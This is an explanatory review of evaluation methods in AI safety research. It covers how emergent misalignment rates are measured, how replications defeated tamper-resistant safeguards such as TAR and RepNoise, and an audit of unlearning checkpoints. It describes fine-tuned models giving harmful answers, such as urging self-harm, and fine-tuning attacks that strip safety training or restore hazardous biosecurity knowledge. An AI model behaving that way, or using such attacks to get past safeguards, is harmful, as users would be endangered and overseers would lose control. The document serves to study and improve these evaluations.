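The eight selected questions are open-ended, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The researchers sample many answers to each, and GPT-4o scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The alignment score measures how well the answer fits human values. The coherence score ignores values and ranges from 0 for text that is not valid English, through 50 for an answer that rambles and seems a bit confused, to 100 for one that shows the model clearly understood the question. According to the paper's supplement, they exclude answers with a coherence score below 50 and count the remaining ones as misaligned if their alignment score is below 30.

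The reason for the coherence filter is much the same as for dropping gradient ascent. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which adopts nearly the same rule, explains that gibberish might get a low alignment score without being harmful.

Neither the *Nature* paper nor its supplement states when the researchers chose 50, or gives results at other values for the chat models. The researchers did check the judge in other ways. In the published peer review file, they describe telling another model to be either evil or helpful and confirming that the judge could distinguish the two. They also compared some of the judge's ratings with their own.

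Betley and colleagues raised the coherence cut-off to 95 for base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. These models often inserted a destructive computer command into an otherwise harmless answer. The judge usually rated such answers as coherent and misaligned, but Betley and colleagues saw them as the insecure coding the models had been trained to do, rather than as misalignment spreading to other subjects. The higher cut-off was thus a post hoc rule, which they disclosed and explained. They also confirmed by hand that the remaining misaligned answers usually contained something worse than insecure code.

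Still, a coherence score detects code only indirectly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), co-written by Betley, adds a more direct check in some experiments. The judge labels answers that are mostly code, or mostly recipes in an experiment where recipes are on topic, and the researchers drop them.

### Eight selected questions and 48 preregistered ones

The 2025 study also used 48 preregistered questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) both cite a misalignment rate of 6% on this set, compared with 20% on the eight selected questions. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original team chose those eight afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior".

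Repeating the test would reveal a lucky seed but not this kind of selection. Asking the same model the same eight questions a thousand more times should again give about 20%, because those questions really do elicit more misaligned answers. The effect of the selection shows up only when the model is tested on new questions.

The 20% is good evidence that the effect exists. The original GPT-4o answered the same eight questions and never gave a misaligned answer, so the questions alone cannot explain the result. But 20% is a poor estimate of how often the fine-tuned model would misbehave on other questions. The 6% is a better estimate because the researchers fixed the questions in advance. It still doesn't measure the rate in everyday use, because the 48 questions include categories such as illegal recommendations and vulnerable users, which are much more likely than ordinary requests to reveal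 a problem.

One of the *Nature* referees asked for more questions because the rate dropped so much on the preregistered set, where it was around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. In the peer review file, the authors reply that they used the preregistered questions to show that the effect was not an artefact of the first eight. They add that GPT-4.1 had much higher rates on the preregistered set, and that the exact figure is not that important because it varies with the model and the prompt. They argue that a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so a few percent of the time.

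This is a good defence of the claim that emergent misalignment exists, but it does not help a paper that compares rates. One of the original authors makes a similar distinction in a comment on *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a 2026 post by Hao and Andrews. He writes that reporting 15% instead of 5% matters less when the question is whether the effect exists, but that researchers who claim one model has more of it than another must make sure the difference does not come from answers that merely resemble the training data.

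Hao and Andrews fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on ordinary datasets and tested it on the 48 preregistered questions. After training on fantasy stories, the model answered a safety question about scuba diving with a long, rambling piece of fiction. They found many answers like this, which the usual judge prompt counted as misaligned. When they described the training data to the judge and told it to discount such answers, the measured rates of misalignment fell.

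The original eight questions are a reasonable guide to the overall size of the effect, judging by a comparison with a much larger test set. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, with 3,202 test items. Across the 104 resulting models, the rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average change in behaviour, compared with 0.90 for all 56 questions.

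The average over the eight questions is less reliable for comparing datasets. Models trained on incorrect financial advice had an average rate of 18% on these questions, and those trained on sycophantic answers had 17%, although the sycophantic data changed behaviour more than twice as much on the broader test. The two measures ranked 21% of dataset pairs in opposite orders.

### Two harmful rates from the same answers

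A mitigation is a change to training that is meant to prevent emergent misalignment. The coherence filter can make a mitigation hard to judge if the mitigation also changes how many answers are coherent. Suppose researchers collect 100 answers before and 100 after a mitigation, with these invented results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent answers | 40 | 70 |
| Coherent harmful answers | 12 | 6 |
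| Coherent harmless answers | 48 | 24 |
| Harmful, as a share of all answers | 12% | 6% |
| Harmful, as a share of coherent answers | 20% | 20% |

A paper that divides by all answers can report that the mitigation halved the harmful rate. A paper that divides by coherent answers would find no change. Both calculations are correct, and they are linked. If $N$ is the number of answers, $I$ the number of incoherent ones and $H$ the number of coherent harmful ones, then

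$$\frac{H}{N} = \frac{H}{N-I}\left(1-\frac{I}{N}\right)$$

The harmful share of all answers equals the share that are coherent multiplied by the harmful share of coherent answers. In the example, the mitigation lowers the coherent share from 60% to 30%, while the harmful share of coherent answers stays at 20%. Harmful answers fall by half, but so do coherent harmless ones, because the model has become worse at answering any question.

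The rate over all answers measures how often a user would get a clearly harmful reply. The rate over coherent answers better reflects what the model does when it still makes sense, but it can also mislead. If a mitigation turned half of the 48 harmless answers into gibberish and left the 12 harmful ones unchanged, the rate over coherent answers would rise from 20% to 33%.

Readers also need the number of excluded answers, because some of them may be harmful. A rambling answer can still encourage someone to hurt themselves. Depending on how many of the incoherent answers were harmful, the total number of harmful answers could be anywhere from 12 to 52 before the mitigation and from 6 to 76 after it. Excluding answers also makes the rate less certain, because the sample is smaller. With 6 harmful answers out of 30, the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 37%, so the data would only weakly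 support even a conclusion of "no change".

Refusals raise the same problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, answers that the judge labels as refusals get no alignment score and are excluded. If 10 of the 60 coherent answers in the example were refusals, removing them would raise the initial rate from 20% to 24%. Domingues and colleagues keep refusals in the denominator when refusing is the right response to a dangerous request, and remove them when the test is whether the model gives a correct or honest answer.

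### Incoherence in mitigation studies

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) report misaligned and incoherent answers side by side in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on several kinds of harmful data, including bad security advice, and tested ways to keep the misalignment from spreading. One method, interleaving, mixes in ordinary instruction data. A variant, Interleaving++, picks examples to which misaligned models assign much lower probability than an aligned model does, and leaves out refusals. Another method, persona vectors, adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training so that training is less likely to build that direction into the weights.

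Their definition counts an answer as misaligned only if it is also coherent, so the first column below appears to be a share of all answers. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Training on bad security advice | Misaligned | Incoherent | Misaligned, as a share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 26.25% | 19.38% | 32.6% |
| Interleaving | 1.38% | 26.05% | 1.9% |
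| Interleaving++ | 1.26% | 14.94% | 1.5% |
| Persona vectors | 1.75% | 5.25% | 1.8% |

Unlike the invented mitigation, all three clearly work with either denominator. The choice matters only for the close comparison between interleaving and persona vectors. Interleaving has the lower rate over all answers, but not after incoherent answers are removed. Each figure comes from a single run, so neither difference means much. The incoherence column is more informative, and Kaczér and colleagues count interleaving's incoherence against it.

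Fine-tuning can also make a control model less coherent. In the same study, 1% of the model's answers were incoherent before fine-tuning, compared with 11% after training on secure code and 19% after training on insecure code. A filter for incoherent answers therefore removes different shares even from a misaligned model and its control.

Nadaf found a case in which incoherence cannot explain the improvement. Removing a small set of directions from the activations of Qwen2.5-14B throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while the average coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3. Removing random directions changed nothing. However, the mitigation also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data.

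Schreiber and Goldstein changed the test more thoroughly. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences, had the models complete them, and compared average alignment scores after training on insecure and secure code. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it with both seeds. They also report that stopping training early avoided the effect in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. They chose the last checkpoint without a statistically significant difference from the control, so a small difference could remain.

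### Other cut-offs and other judges

Most of these studies count an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30, but their coherence rules differ.

| Study | Coherence score an answer needs |
|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | 50 or more (95 or more for base models) |
| Nadaf | 50 or more |
| Kaczér and colleagues | Above 50 |
| Domingues and colleagues | Above 50 |
| *Conditional misalignment* | Above 50 (above 99 for questions placed inside program code) |

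*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) requires a coherence score of at least 70. Even the difference between "50 or more" and "above 50" may matter, because the judge's instructions give 50 as the score for a rambling answer, so some answers may well score exactly 50.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested such details by rescoring the same answers. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at a cut-off counted. These results came from single scores from the judge. Betley and colleagues average over the judge's probabilities for every possible number, which should reduce the effect but may not remove it. Nadaf's judge gave only about ten different alignment scores, so the rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular number.

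A small audit on a personal blog, *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, found an even wider range. Three judges scored the same 400 answers from a model trained on risky financial advice, and the misalignment rates were 9.85%, 5.75% and 0.50%. The lowest came from Llama-3.1-8B, which missed most of the answers that the blog's author had marked by hand as misaligned.

Comparisons within a study can be more stable than the rates themselves. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) moved the alignment cut-off from 20 to 40 in five steps, and at every step more than 96% of its 75 runs still changed in the same direction. This test kept the coherence cut-off fixed, but Domingues and colleagues used coherence cut-offs of 30, 50 and 70 to check whether their ranking of models would hold. The check matters because the share of coherent answers in their study fell by an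 average of 26.5 percentage points for one model and 23 for another. They warn that the remaining answers may not be representative.

A rule set in advance can also limit the choice of judge. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a study of mitigations, committed beforehand to adopting a new main judge only if its scores had a correlation of at least 0.9 with GPT-4o's and one set of comparisons kept the same direction in every seed. The new judge passed, with a correlation of 0.95. The paper also reports results from a third judge, whose scores matched GPT-4o's almost as closely but put fewer answers below the cut-off. One conclusion, that two kinds of training data worked equally well, held under the first two judges but not the third.

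Some misaligned answers appear even after harmless training. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular tastes in art and style, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. That is close to GPT-4o's 6% on the preregistered questions, although the models and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison. Nadaf also tested the original control, in which the same insecure code is presented as being for teaching, on Qwen2.5-14B with the eight selected questions. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while the control models did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Without the control, the insecure-code results would have looked like a modest replication of the original finding.

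## Tamper-resistant safeguards: replication under other random seeds

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further, including people who want to undo its safety training. Most safeguards fail quickly, because a few steps of fine-tuning can make a model comply with requests it used to refuse, or bring back knowledge that an unlearning method seemed to remove. A tamper-resistant safeguard is meant to keep working after such an attack, or at least to make the attack require much more computing power. Nobody expects it to stop an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could train a new model without the safeguard.

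To test such a safeguard, researchers have to attack it themselves. How good it looks then depends on how well they attack.

### The first results for TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It begins with an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. The second stage rehearses attacks. Each round fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, measures how much the attack achieved, and adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would achieve less:

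$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\left[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(a(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after attack $a$. The first loss is low if the attack has failed, and the second protects the model's other abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried the reversed loss from gradient ascent as $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$, but the model learned to resist only the first few steps of an attack. They had more success rewarding high entropy on hazardous text. Entropy is highest when the model assigns every possible next token the same probability.

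TAR was applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the resulting model was subjected to 28 fine-tuning attacks. Most attacks ran for 1,000 steps, and some ran for 5,000. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%, and on MMLU subjects unrelated to biosecurity.

| Safeguard | Other subjects, before attack | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, average after attack |
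|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Max Entropy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 60.1% |
| Min Posterior | 65.6% | 50.4% | 57.2% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 58.2% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 57.7% |
| TAR | 54.9% | 24.0% | 31.3% |

The abstract stated that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The paper acknowledges that two of the 28 attacks, both using efficient methods such as LoRA, defeated TAR.

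TAR's lead over the four baselines is large, but none of them trains against attacks. MLAC and SOPHON, two older methods that were closer competitors, appear only in an appendix, in adapted form, because they needed substantial changes to work on language models. When one of the test attacks broke an early version of TAR, the team added a short form of it to the training. In the updated paper, this addition lowered average biosecurity accuracy after attack from 44.9% to 35.2%. Patching known weaknesses is a sensible way to build a defence, but it makes the test attacks less different from those used in training.

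### Running the same attack five times

Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and another safeguard, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025; preprint December 2024). Rosati and colleagues developed RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers toward random noise. They reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

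The original RepNoise code always used the attack's training data in the same order, so every run of an attack produced the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack with five seeds, without changing the model, code or other settings. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected model subjected to the same attack.

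For TAR, they repeated three of the original attacks, again with five seeds each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and the third partly succeeded, reaching about 45% accuracy on biosecurity questions. All three reported accuracies fell within the range of the reruns, but the most successful run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the accuracy of the model without TAR. With 1,273 biosecurity questions, the standard error is only about 1.4 percentage points, so luck on the test cannot explain a jump from 25% to 60%.

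Qi and colleagues then changed other details of the evaluation.

| Detail changed | Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training software instead of the inventors' own | Both | Attacks succeeded more consistently |
| Slightly different training schedule | TAR | An unreliable attack became consistently successful |
| Usual chat format, with answers taken from the full reply | First TAR model | Biosecurity accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% without any fine-tuning |

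The new schedule needed almost no extra computing, and Qi and colleagues used only the kind of attack that both teams had set out to resist. They also checked their reimplementations with both teams.

They suspect that TAR works partly by making the first steps of an attack unstable, which damages the model before it can relearn anything. An attack that avoids this damage succeeds. Their tests also suggest that the model never lost the hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning TAR's model on biology text from its retain set, which should not have contained the hazardous material, restored much of its biosecurity accuracy. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to bring back many harmful answers.

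TAR also damaged the model more than the original measure of utility showed. MMLU accuracy fell from 65.7% to 55.0%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. The model often wrote nonsense, even when asked basic biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied more often with harmful requests outside the area TAR was meant to protect, presumably because the new training had weakened its earlier refusal training.

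### Two errors and a narrower claim

Tamirisa and colleagues explain in the updated paper that two errors had affected their first results. The first was in the retain data, a general collection of instructions and answers. It contained a considerable amount of forget-set material, so TAR was training the model to preserve some of the knowledge it was supposed to suppress. They cleaned the data and retrained their models with the same method and settings. Qi and colleagues confirmed that changing the chat format no longer raised the new model's biosecurity accuracy. However, the new model answered harmless biology questions much less fluently than the old one.

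The second error was in a tool that feeds data to several processors at once. The tool replaced the researchers' chosen seeds with a default seed, so the test attacks repeated only data orders from TAR's training. This leakage between training and test was hard to notice because the settings listed different seeds, and a reader would reasonably have assumed that the data orders differed.

After fixing the tool, Tamirisa and colleagues ran a 1,000-step attack five times with different data orders. The attacker's loss stayed high in every run for about 500 steps, and then the runs diverged, as Qi and colleagues had found. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore report results at 500 steps in the updated paper and average each attack over three seeds. Average biosecurity accuracy after attack is 35.2%. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" instead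 of thousands.

The team chose 500 steps after seeing where the safeguard became unreliable. They disclose this and show the longer runs, so readers can see what the shorter test leaves out. The 35.2% figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 31.3%, because both the model and the attacks had changed.

The reruns showed that TAR does not reliably withstand 1,000 steps of attack, let alone thousands. They also make it hard to maintain that TAR removes knowledge or leaves other abilities largely intact, but they do not show that TAR has no effect. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for 1,000 steps, so they did not directly test the narrower claim about 500 steps, although attacks using their changed schedule might succeed sooner than those in the updated paper.

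TAR also kept its advantage over simpler safeguards, at least against the original kinds of attack. In one of the original comparisons, an attack on LLMU took fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss down to the level of recovered knowledge. In the updated paper, biosecurity accuracy after attack was 61.6% with TAR's starting safeguard alone and 35.2% with the full method, which adds rehearsed attacks. The advantage does not depend entirely on TAR's loss of general knowledge. A gentler version kept 62.5% accuracy on other subjects, close to the baselines' 65%, and had 39.9% accuracy on biosecurity after attack. Qi and colleagues did not run their new tests on RMU or LLMU, so they left the ranking of the methods open.

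### Why the attack has to be strong

Like a badly tuned baseline, a badly tuned attack makes a new method look better, but it also makes every other defence in the table look better. Using the same attack settings against every safeguard is not a fair test either, because the settings that undo RMU may not be the best ones against TAR.

Seeds also matter in a different way here. The best of 20 runs exaggerates how good a new method is, but an attacker really can run the attack 20 times, check which attempt worked and keep that model. The most successful run is therefore the relevant one for a security claim. If an attack succeeds in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent runs is

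$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an attack succeeds on 20% of random seeds, a single run will miss the weakness four times out of five. Three runs would reveal it 49% of the time, and five runs 67% of the time. Even if the attack failed in all five runs, a true success rate of up to 45% would be compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level.

Averaging over three seeds, as the updated TAR paper does, makes the reported figure less dependent on luck, but it can also hide a successful attack. If three runs ended at 62%, 28% and 27%, the average of 39% would look like a partly successful defence, even though the attacker would have a model that scores 62%.

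Averaging over different attacks has the same drawback. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of TAR's 28 attacks were variations of fine-tuning on one dataset, while only two used LoRA. If two attacks restored accuracy to 70% and the other 26 left it at 28%, the average would be 31%, even though an attacker could choose one of the two that worked. An average is more useful for questions such as how often ordinary users would remove a safeguard by accident.

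No test can cover every possible attack, so Qi and colleagues recommend stating exactly which attacks a safeguard should withstand. They compare this to a safe's rating, which may certify that the safe resists an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A safeguard that reliably withstands 500 steps of specified kinds of fine-tuning could still be useful, as long as nobody presents it as protection against fine-tuning in general.

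### Small test sets and different software

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found similar problems in tests that attack a model through its prompt without changing its weights. Common datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers use as few as 40 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 42% to 58%. If it succeeds on 20 of 40, the interval is about 34% to 66%, so a test this small can distinguish two defences only if their results are very different.

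A larger dataset would not remove differences in implementation. Beyer and colleagues ran one well-known attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several plausible versions, varying details such as the chat template, the model's numerical precision and the filter for unusual characters. Among the versions that included a system prompt, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. A researcher who copied a baseline's 85% from another paper and measured 71% for a new defence could report a 14-point improvement that came entirely from differences in implementation.

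Small subsets save compute for the first team, but Beyer and colleagues note that they increase the total compute used. If each paper selects its own prompts, later researchers have to rerun every baseline to make a fair comparison. They recommend using full datasets or, where that takes too much compute, a small subset that everyone shares.

### How defences rank under a stronger test

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and reported the one that made the model most harmful. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests.

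They also allowed an attack to lower accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, some attacks scored well by breaking the model, much as gradient ascent does in unlearning. One defended model went from 40% accuracy to 0% while its answers still counted as harmful.

For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.68 within this limit. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. In the February 2026 results, the order of the two leading defences depends on whether they are compared on the average attack, the worst attack or utility.

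Hossain and colleagues favour Triplet, a defence that trains the model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless text apart. It lowered average harmfulness across the malicious attacks by 0.25, from 0.77 for the undefended model, and largely preserved utility. But its highest harmfulness score was only 0.01 below the undefended model's highest, 0.88, so an attacker who tries several methods would gain almost as much from the defended model as from the undefended one.

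TAR reduced the worst score by more, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 16% before any attack, compared with 44% for the undefended model. Most questions have ten options, so guessing gets about 10%. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, and the rest came from answers in the wrong format. A model this weak may score low on harmfulness partly because it cannot write a convincing answer to anything. The size of TAR's benefit is also uncertain, because the paper gives the reduction as 0.21, which would put TAR's worst score at about 0.67, but says that every model with more than 1 billion parameters exceeded 0.77.

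The limit on lost utility affects the results too. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a 20% drop, harmfulness rose especially sharply for Triplet and three of the Qwen models. They measured accuracy on only 140 questions, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points for a model that scores 44%. Some attacks probably fell within or outside the limit by chance.

TamperBench is a much stronger test than a fixed list of settings, but its ranking covers only defences that train a model to refuse. It leaves out models that never learned the dangerous material because developers filtered it from the training data. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, calls this filtering the biggest advance so far. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* adds that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, since they can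 manipulate its prompts and activations instead. TamperBench includes one attack on internal representations, which was relatively mild against the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

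## An audit of 263 published unlearning models

Qi and colleagues had to run new attacks to find out how much TAR's results depended on the seed. When researchers publish their unlearned models, others can check the results more directly by loading the models and recomputing the reported scores. Shen and Li (2026) did this for 263 image classifiers in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*. They then changed the data used to compute each network's batch normalization statistics, a detail few papers record, and checked whether the results held.

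### Batch normalization statistics

An image classifier passes a picture through many layers, and each layer has many channels that respond to patterns such as edges or textures. Batch normalization keeps the values in each channel on a similar scale:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $x$ is a value in the channel, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the channel's values, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ like any other weights, but during training the layer calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch of images. It also keeps a running average of them for use after training, when the model may see only one image at a time. The published checkpoint includes these averages. According to Saffarini's *Testing the "Benign Running Statistics" Hypothesis*, researchers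 widely treat them as a harmless approximation.

A retrained reference is trained only on the retain set, so its running averages come only from that data. An unlearned model starts with the original model's averages, which also include the forget set. Some unlearning code changes the weights without updating these averages, while other code keeps updating them, often on batches that contain forget-set images. With a common setting, each batch replaces 10% of the running average, so only about 0.5% of the original average remains after 50 batches.

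Updating the averages can break a model. In *PURGE*, Jawandhia, Ahuja and colleagues (2026) made a classifier forget one class of CIFAR-10. Batches containing only images from that class overwrote the averages, and test accuracy fell to 21.6% within a few hundred steps. The researchers found the cause while debugging, and the problem did not recur after they froze the averages. They say it is rarely documented.

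Leaving the averages unchanged can also do damage. Suppose a channel's values had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the original model, and unlearning shifts the mean to 3 by changing the weights of earlier layers. If the stored mean is still 2, the layer passes on values that are one standard deviation too high.

Shen and Li measured the cost of such a mismatch on classifiers they had trained themselves. They ran each unlearning method twice, ending with identical weights but with updated statistics in one copy and the original statistics in the other. Keeping the original statistics cost 9.5 points of test accuracy after plain fine-tuning and 75.8 points after a method that relabels the forget set. (Jawandhia and colleagues avoided this because their model also used the frozen statistics during unlearning, so its weights could adapt to them.)

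### Refitting the statistics without changing the weights

Shen and Li found only two public releases that list results for each checkpoint in a form an outsider can reproduce. *MU-Bench* (Cheng and Amiri, 2024) is a benchmark in which models have to forget up to 10% of their training data, chosen at random. The audit uses its CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers. The other release is *Unlearning Comparator* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a tool for comparing unlearned models visually, whose CIFAR-10 classifiers have to forget one whole class.

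Only the second release includes retrained references. Cheng and Amiri argue against using them, partly because a model can unlearn well without resembling the reference.

For each checkpoint, Shen and Li first recomputed the published accuracies and kept the checkpoint only if every figure matched to within two percentage points. They then ran 8,000 retained training images through the network and calculated the exact mean and variance of every channel. They worked one layer at a time, so that each layer's inputs reflected the new statistics of the layers before it. They used a digital fingerprint to confirm that the weights had not changed. Finally, they recomputed the accuracies on images outside those 8,000.

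The audit describes the refit as a second reasonable convention, not a correction. It also refitted the ten retrained references in Unlearning Comparator, to check that refitting gives statistics close to those a retrained model already has. The new statistics differed from the stored ones by a median of only 0.0019 of a channel's standard deviation, and the references' accuracy changed by an average of 0.014 points. In the same release, refitting raised accuracy on the retained classes by 1.9 points for AdvNegGrad, a form of gradient difference, so part of the published gap between this method and the reference came from the statistics.

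For the 221 MU-Bench checkpoints, the audit repeated the refit ten times with different retained images. It counted an accuracy as moved only if it rose by more than 1.2 points in all ten refits. That threshold is the typical spread between seeds in MU-Bench's published results. If the true median shift were exactly 1.2 points, each refit would have an even chance of exceeding it, and all ten would do so once in 1,024 times.

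### How many results moved

Forget-set accuracy changed in 47 of the 221 checkpoints (21%), by a median of 2.2 points. Retain-set accuracy changed in 39 and test accuracy in 40. The count is 56 with a margin of 1.0 point, 31 with 1.5 points, and 23 with 2.0 points. Twenty-three is too few to pass the correction Shen and Li apply for running 221 tests at once.

Accuracy rose on retained and test images as well as on the forget set, so it is more likely that the published statistics made these models slightly worse at everything than that they hid knowledge the models still had.

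Shen and Li tested this with the ten checkpoints that had moved most and the ten that had moved least. They replaced some of the retained images used for the refit with forget-set images, in proportion to the forget set's share of the training data. This changed forget-set accuracy by 0.015 points on average, and including the whole forget set changed it by 0.057, so the choice of images made almost no difference. But the stored statistics were nearly three times as far from the refitted ones in the ten checkpoints that had moved most as in the ten that had moved least. They conclude that the weights had changed without the stored statistics being updated to match.

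The breakdown by method is available for the first eight refits, after which 48 checkpoints still qualified.

| Method | CIFAR-100 checkpoints that moved | CIFAR-10 checkpoints that moved |
|---|---|---|
| Bad teaching | 12 of 18 | 8 of 40 |
| Gradient ascent | 8 of 45 | 14 of 55 |
| Random labels | 0 of 8 | 6 of 55 |

The paper's title attributes the movement to individual checkpoints, and the best evidence for this comes from gradient ascent on CIFAR-100. The average shift there was 0.83 points, which Shen and Li treat as equivalent to zero under their margin, but eight of the 45 checkpoints still moved. Someone who has downloaded one of these models therefore learns little about it from the method's average.

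The method matters too. Before comparing the shifts, Shen and Li examined each method's code, or its definition where the code did not run, to see whether it updated the statistics on batches containing forget-set images. The shift averaged 1.9 points for methods that did so heavily and 0.03 points for those that never did. Shen and Li could not estimate the average precisely for bad teaching, the method with the largest shift on CIFAR-100, because its checkpoints came from only three variants, which behaved differently from one another. The 90% interval for that average ran from −0.12 to 5.06 points.

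### Pass marks and rankings

According to Shen and Li, a MU-Bench model passes if its accuracies on the forget set and the test set differ by at most five percentage points. The idea is that forgotten images should be like images the model has never seen.

One of the CIFAR-100 classifiers had unlearned 2% of its training images through bad teaching, which trains a model to imitate an incompetent network on the forget set and the original model on the retain set. As published, the gap between the two accuracies was 0.0414, and the model passed. The refit raised the gap to 0.0573, so the model failed even though its weights hadn't changed.

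The new gap is 0.73 points beyond the pass mark. Shen and Li refitted models that had never undergone unlearning and estimated that ordinary recalibration can account for up to 0.736 points, so this change is just within the background variation.

Across MU-Bench, the refit changed 14 verdicts. Eight of the 71 passing CIFAR-100 classifiers now failed, four of the 42 failing ones that Shen and Li could reproduce now passed, and the verdicts on two CIFAR-10 classifiers also changed. Twelve of the 14 changes remained when Shen and Li started from the published figures instead of the ones they had recomputed.

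The abstract reports these twelve changes, then four that exceed the background variation and two that also held in all ten refits. Judging by the appendix, the four appear not to be a subset of the twelve, although the abstract reads as though each group were part of the one before. All twelve appear to come from MU-Bench, while two of the four come from Unlearning Comparator, which has a different pass mark. The two that met every test are CIFAR-10 classifiers from MU-Bench. Shen and Li treat the changes as proof that a verdict can depend on the statistics, but they don't estimate how often this happens.

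They also trained 45 CIFAR-100 classifiers, using settings meant to put the gap near the pass mark. The refit changed accuracy in 20 of them, judged by a margin suited to these models, but it changed no verdicts. It tended to raise forget-set accuracy more than test accuracy, which widened the gap. Most of the classifiers were already failing, so a wider gap could not change their verdict.

The pass mark is a weak test of unlearning, because a broken model that guesses on every image has almost no gap. Shen and Li trained another set of 40 models, and all of them passed, including four whose weights were no longer finite numbers after gradient ascent. Gradient ascent also produced 45 of the 72 passing CIFAR-100 checkpoints in MU-Bench, although Cheng and Amiri found that it usually seriously damaged performance on retained and test data. A changed verdict therefore shows that the published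 decision was fragile, but it is weak evidence about whether the model had forgotten anything.

The ranking of methods matters more than the pass mark to someone choosing between them. Shen and Li compared 32 pairs of methods before and after the refit. No pairs changed order on forget-set accuracy, and three did on test accuracy. If the refit raises both methods' scores by similar amounts, their ranking stays the same. These results are reassuring about the methods that remained in the audit, but one of the leading methods was no longer in it.

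### Why SalUn dropped out

SalUn finds the weights that the forget set influences most, gives the forget-set images random labels, and retrains mainly those weights. Cheng and Amiri name SalUn and plain random labelling as the two most effective general methods on MU-Bench.

Shen and Li tried to reproduce 327 checkpoints in the three groups that make up the audit's main total. They failed with 64, of which 63 were SalUn models. They could not reproduce any SalUn model from MU-Bench, including the CIFAR-100 ones, which had already missed the pass mark and so would not have been in the main count anyway. They did reproduce two of the ten SalUn models from Unlearning Comparator.

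The paper presents reproduction as a condition that every checkpoint had to meet before the refit. It does not explicitly say whether the preregistration fixed the tolerance of 0.02. Even if Shen and Li chose the tolerance late, they would have had little control over the outcome, because the rule compares two sets of figures from before the refit, so a checkpoint could not fail for moving too much or too little.

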